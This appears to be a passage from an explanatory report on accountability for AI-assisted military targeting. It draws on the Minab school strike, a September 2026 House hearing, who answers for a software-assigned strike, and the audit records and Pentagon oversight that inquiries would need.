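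The reporting doesn't establish that AI independently chose the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that Maven recommended the site as a target, which is a second-hand account of an unpublished inquiry. Even if the claim is right, recommending a target is a different step from choosing the weapon. No public evidence shows that an auction or any other allocation software caused the strike. The known failure was the false description of the site, which a better match between weapon and target would not have corrected.

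The legal question is whether the planners did everything feasible to verify the target. A planner may see only an old database entry, but the force also had the 2019 note and recent images. Poor connections between databases are a weak excuse if "feasible" covers information that other parts of the force already hold. If it covers only what the planner could find in the time available, the decision to shorten that time needs scrutiny too. The UN-backed inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its report isn't binding, and no court has ruled on the strike.

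### The September hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. The commission can investigate and publicise problems but can't write legislation. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a company that supplies its software, so the hearing covered concerns about military AI more fully than the replies to them.

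Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Oliverio. She questioned whether a person who supervises several systems can spot a wrong recommendation in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster strikes make it hard to determine afterwards whether anyone exercised judgement. Both concerns apply to software that proposes strikes and to weapons that fire by themselves.

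Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies ethics, argued that policymakers should consider whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails and whether people can audit its decisions, as well as how autonomous it is. A small change in the input to a statistical system can produce a very different recommendation. Conventional assignment software can do that too, as when an error of 0.05 in one kill probability changed the best plan for weapons A, B and C. But staff can rerun that calculation and find the number that caused the change, which may be impossible with a complex model.

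### Who answers for a bad assignment

Suppose the software recommends the bomb for the launcher beside the village, a commander approves it and three civilians die. The missiles were available, but the commander's screen showed only the first choice. Several people contributed:

| Person | Contribution | Likely defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requester | Reported the launcher and marked it urgent | Didn't choose the weapon |
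| Supplier | Offered the bomb and estimated its effects | Didn't know that the missiles were available |
| Officer who set the values | Raised the value of launchers from 10 to 100 | Acted a week earlier, because of a different threat |
| Developer | Designed a screen with one recommendation | Followed the military's specification |
| Approving commander | Approved the strike | Saw a lawful strike and no alternative |

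Each defence is at least plausible, which supports the argument that software can leave no one responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued similarly about autonomous weapons in 2007, concluding that it could be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander and pointless to blame the machine. Responsibility is easier to assign when software only recommends, because a person makes the final decision. But if that person couldn't see the alternatives, they may take the blame for a choice that other people had largely made.

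The usual view is that command responsibility already covers tasks assigned by software. In military practice, commanders answer for what their units do, including how they use their equipment. The commander who approved the assignment could have asked for other options, and a senior commander could have required the screen to show them.

The legal doctrine with the same name is narrower. It makes a commander criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or had reason to know about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Software can't commit a crime, and a supplier's honest mistake usually isn't one. The approving commander is also directly responsible for their own decision, but a war crime conviction generally requires proof of intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness. A commander who honestly relied on wrong information on a screen will often have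 committed no crime. Software didn't create this limit, which also applies to a commander misled by an old paper map.

The state's responsibility is more certain. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States joined, makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. If the strike broke the law, the state would be responsible for it even if no individual was guilty of a crime. That should help victims claim compensation, but they may have no court that can hear the claim. The army would also still have to work out which officer or procedure to correct.

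Developers will probably bear less of the responsibility. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, a US contractor can usually avoid liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The Pentagon now also wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In early 2026 it took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to remove contract limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The less control a developer has over how the military uses its software, the weaker the case for blaming it for a particular strike, but it would still be reasonable to blame a developer that hid a known fault.

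The argument that no one is responsible is therefore strongest for criminal punishment and weakest for state responsibility. Armed forces can assign duties more clearly before a strike. At Minab, some personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, while Palantir says this wasn't its job. The law placed the duty to verify on the planners and commanders, whatever they expected from the software. But if an armed force wants the checking done, it has to name someone to do it and give them enough time.

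In the village example, the army could require an officer to sign each change in target values and state when it expires. The officer who raised the value of launchers would then answer for that change, and the commander who approved the strike a week later would know that the higher value might no longer apply.

### The records an inquiry would need

An investigator needs to know more than who pressed the button. For the strike beside the village, the useful records would include these:

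| Record | Question it could answer |
| --- | --- |
| Bids received, with their senders and times | Did the missile crew offer to strike? |
| Target values in force, with the name of whoever set them | Why did the bomb rank above the missiles? |
| Options rejected, with the reasons | Did the software discard the missiles because of an old fuel limit? |
| The approver's screen and the time taken to approve | Could the commander have compared the weapons? |
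| The intelligence used, with its date | When did anyone last check who lived nearby? |

The investigator would also need the exact version of the software and its settings, including its planning horizon. With a conventional solver, the investigator could then usually repeat the calculation and see what would have happened if the launcher had still been worth 10 points. A language model might produce a different output when run again, so the record would have to include the original output. The model's explanation is a poor substitute, as the German experiment showed.

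Storing the records isn't a serious obstacle. If software produces 6,000 options an hour, as two companies' programs did in an Air Force trial, and each takes 10 kilobytes, the total is about 1.4 gigabytes a day. Collecting records from an auction without a central auctioneer is harder, because some of the units that hold them may not survive, and sending copies elsewhere means more transmissions. The records would also need strong protection, since bids reveal how well each weapon works. Investigators would need clearance to see the secret methods behind some bids.

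Approval times are easy to misread without records of any earlier reviews of the target. Officers who know that their superiors check only the time can also leave a proposal open for two minutes without reading it.

The 2023 directive requires data sources and technologies in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be auditable, but weaker rules cover software outside those systems. The Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, include real-time monitoring. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after it went into use, and officials from four said their system's requirements weren't aligned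 with the tenets. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the whole department.

The office that oversees the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The staff shortage makes it less likely that anyone checks whether records are complete, though it doesn't show that any are missing.

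After the Minab strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Answering them would require the database entry that planners saw, its date, the name of anyone who checked it and how long they had to do so. The Pentagon has not made those records public.
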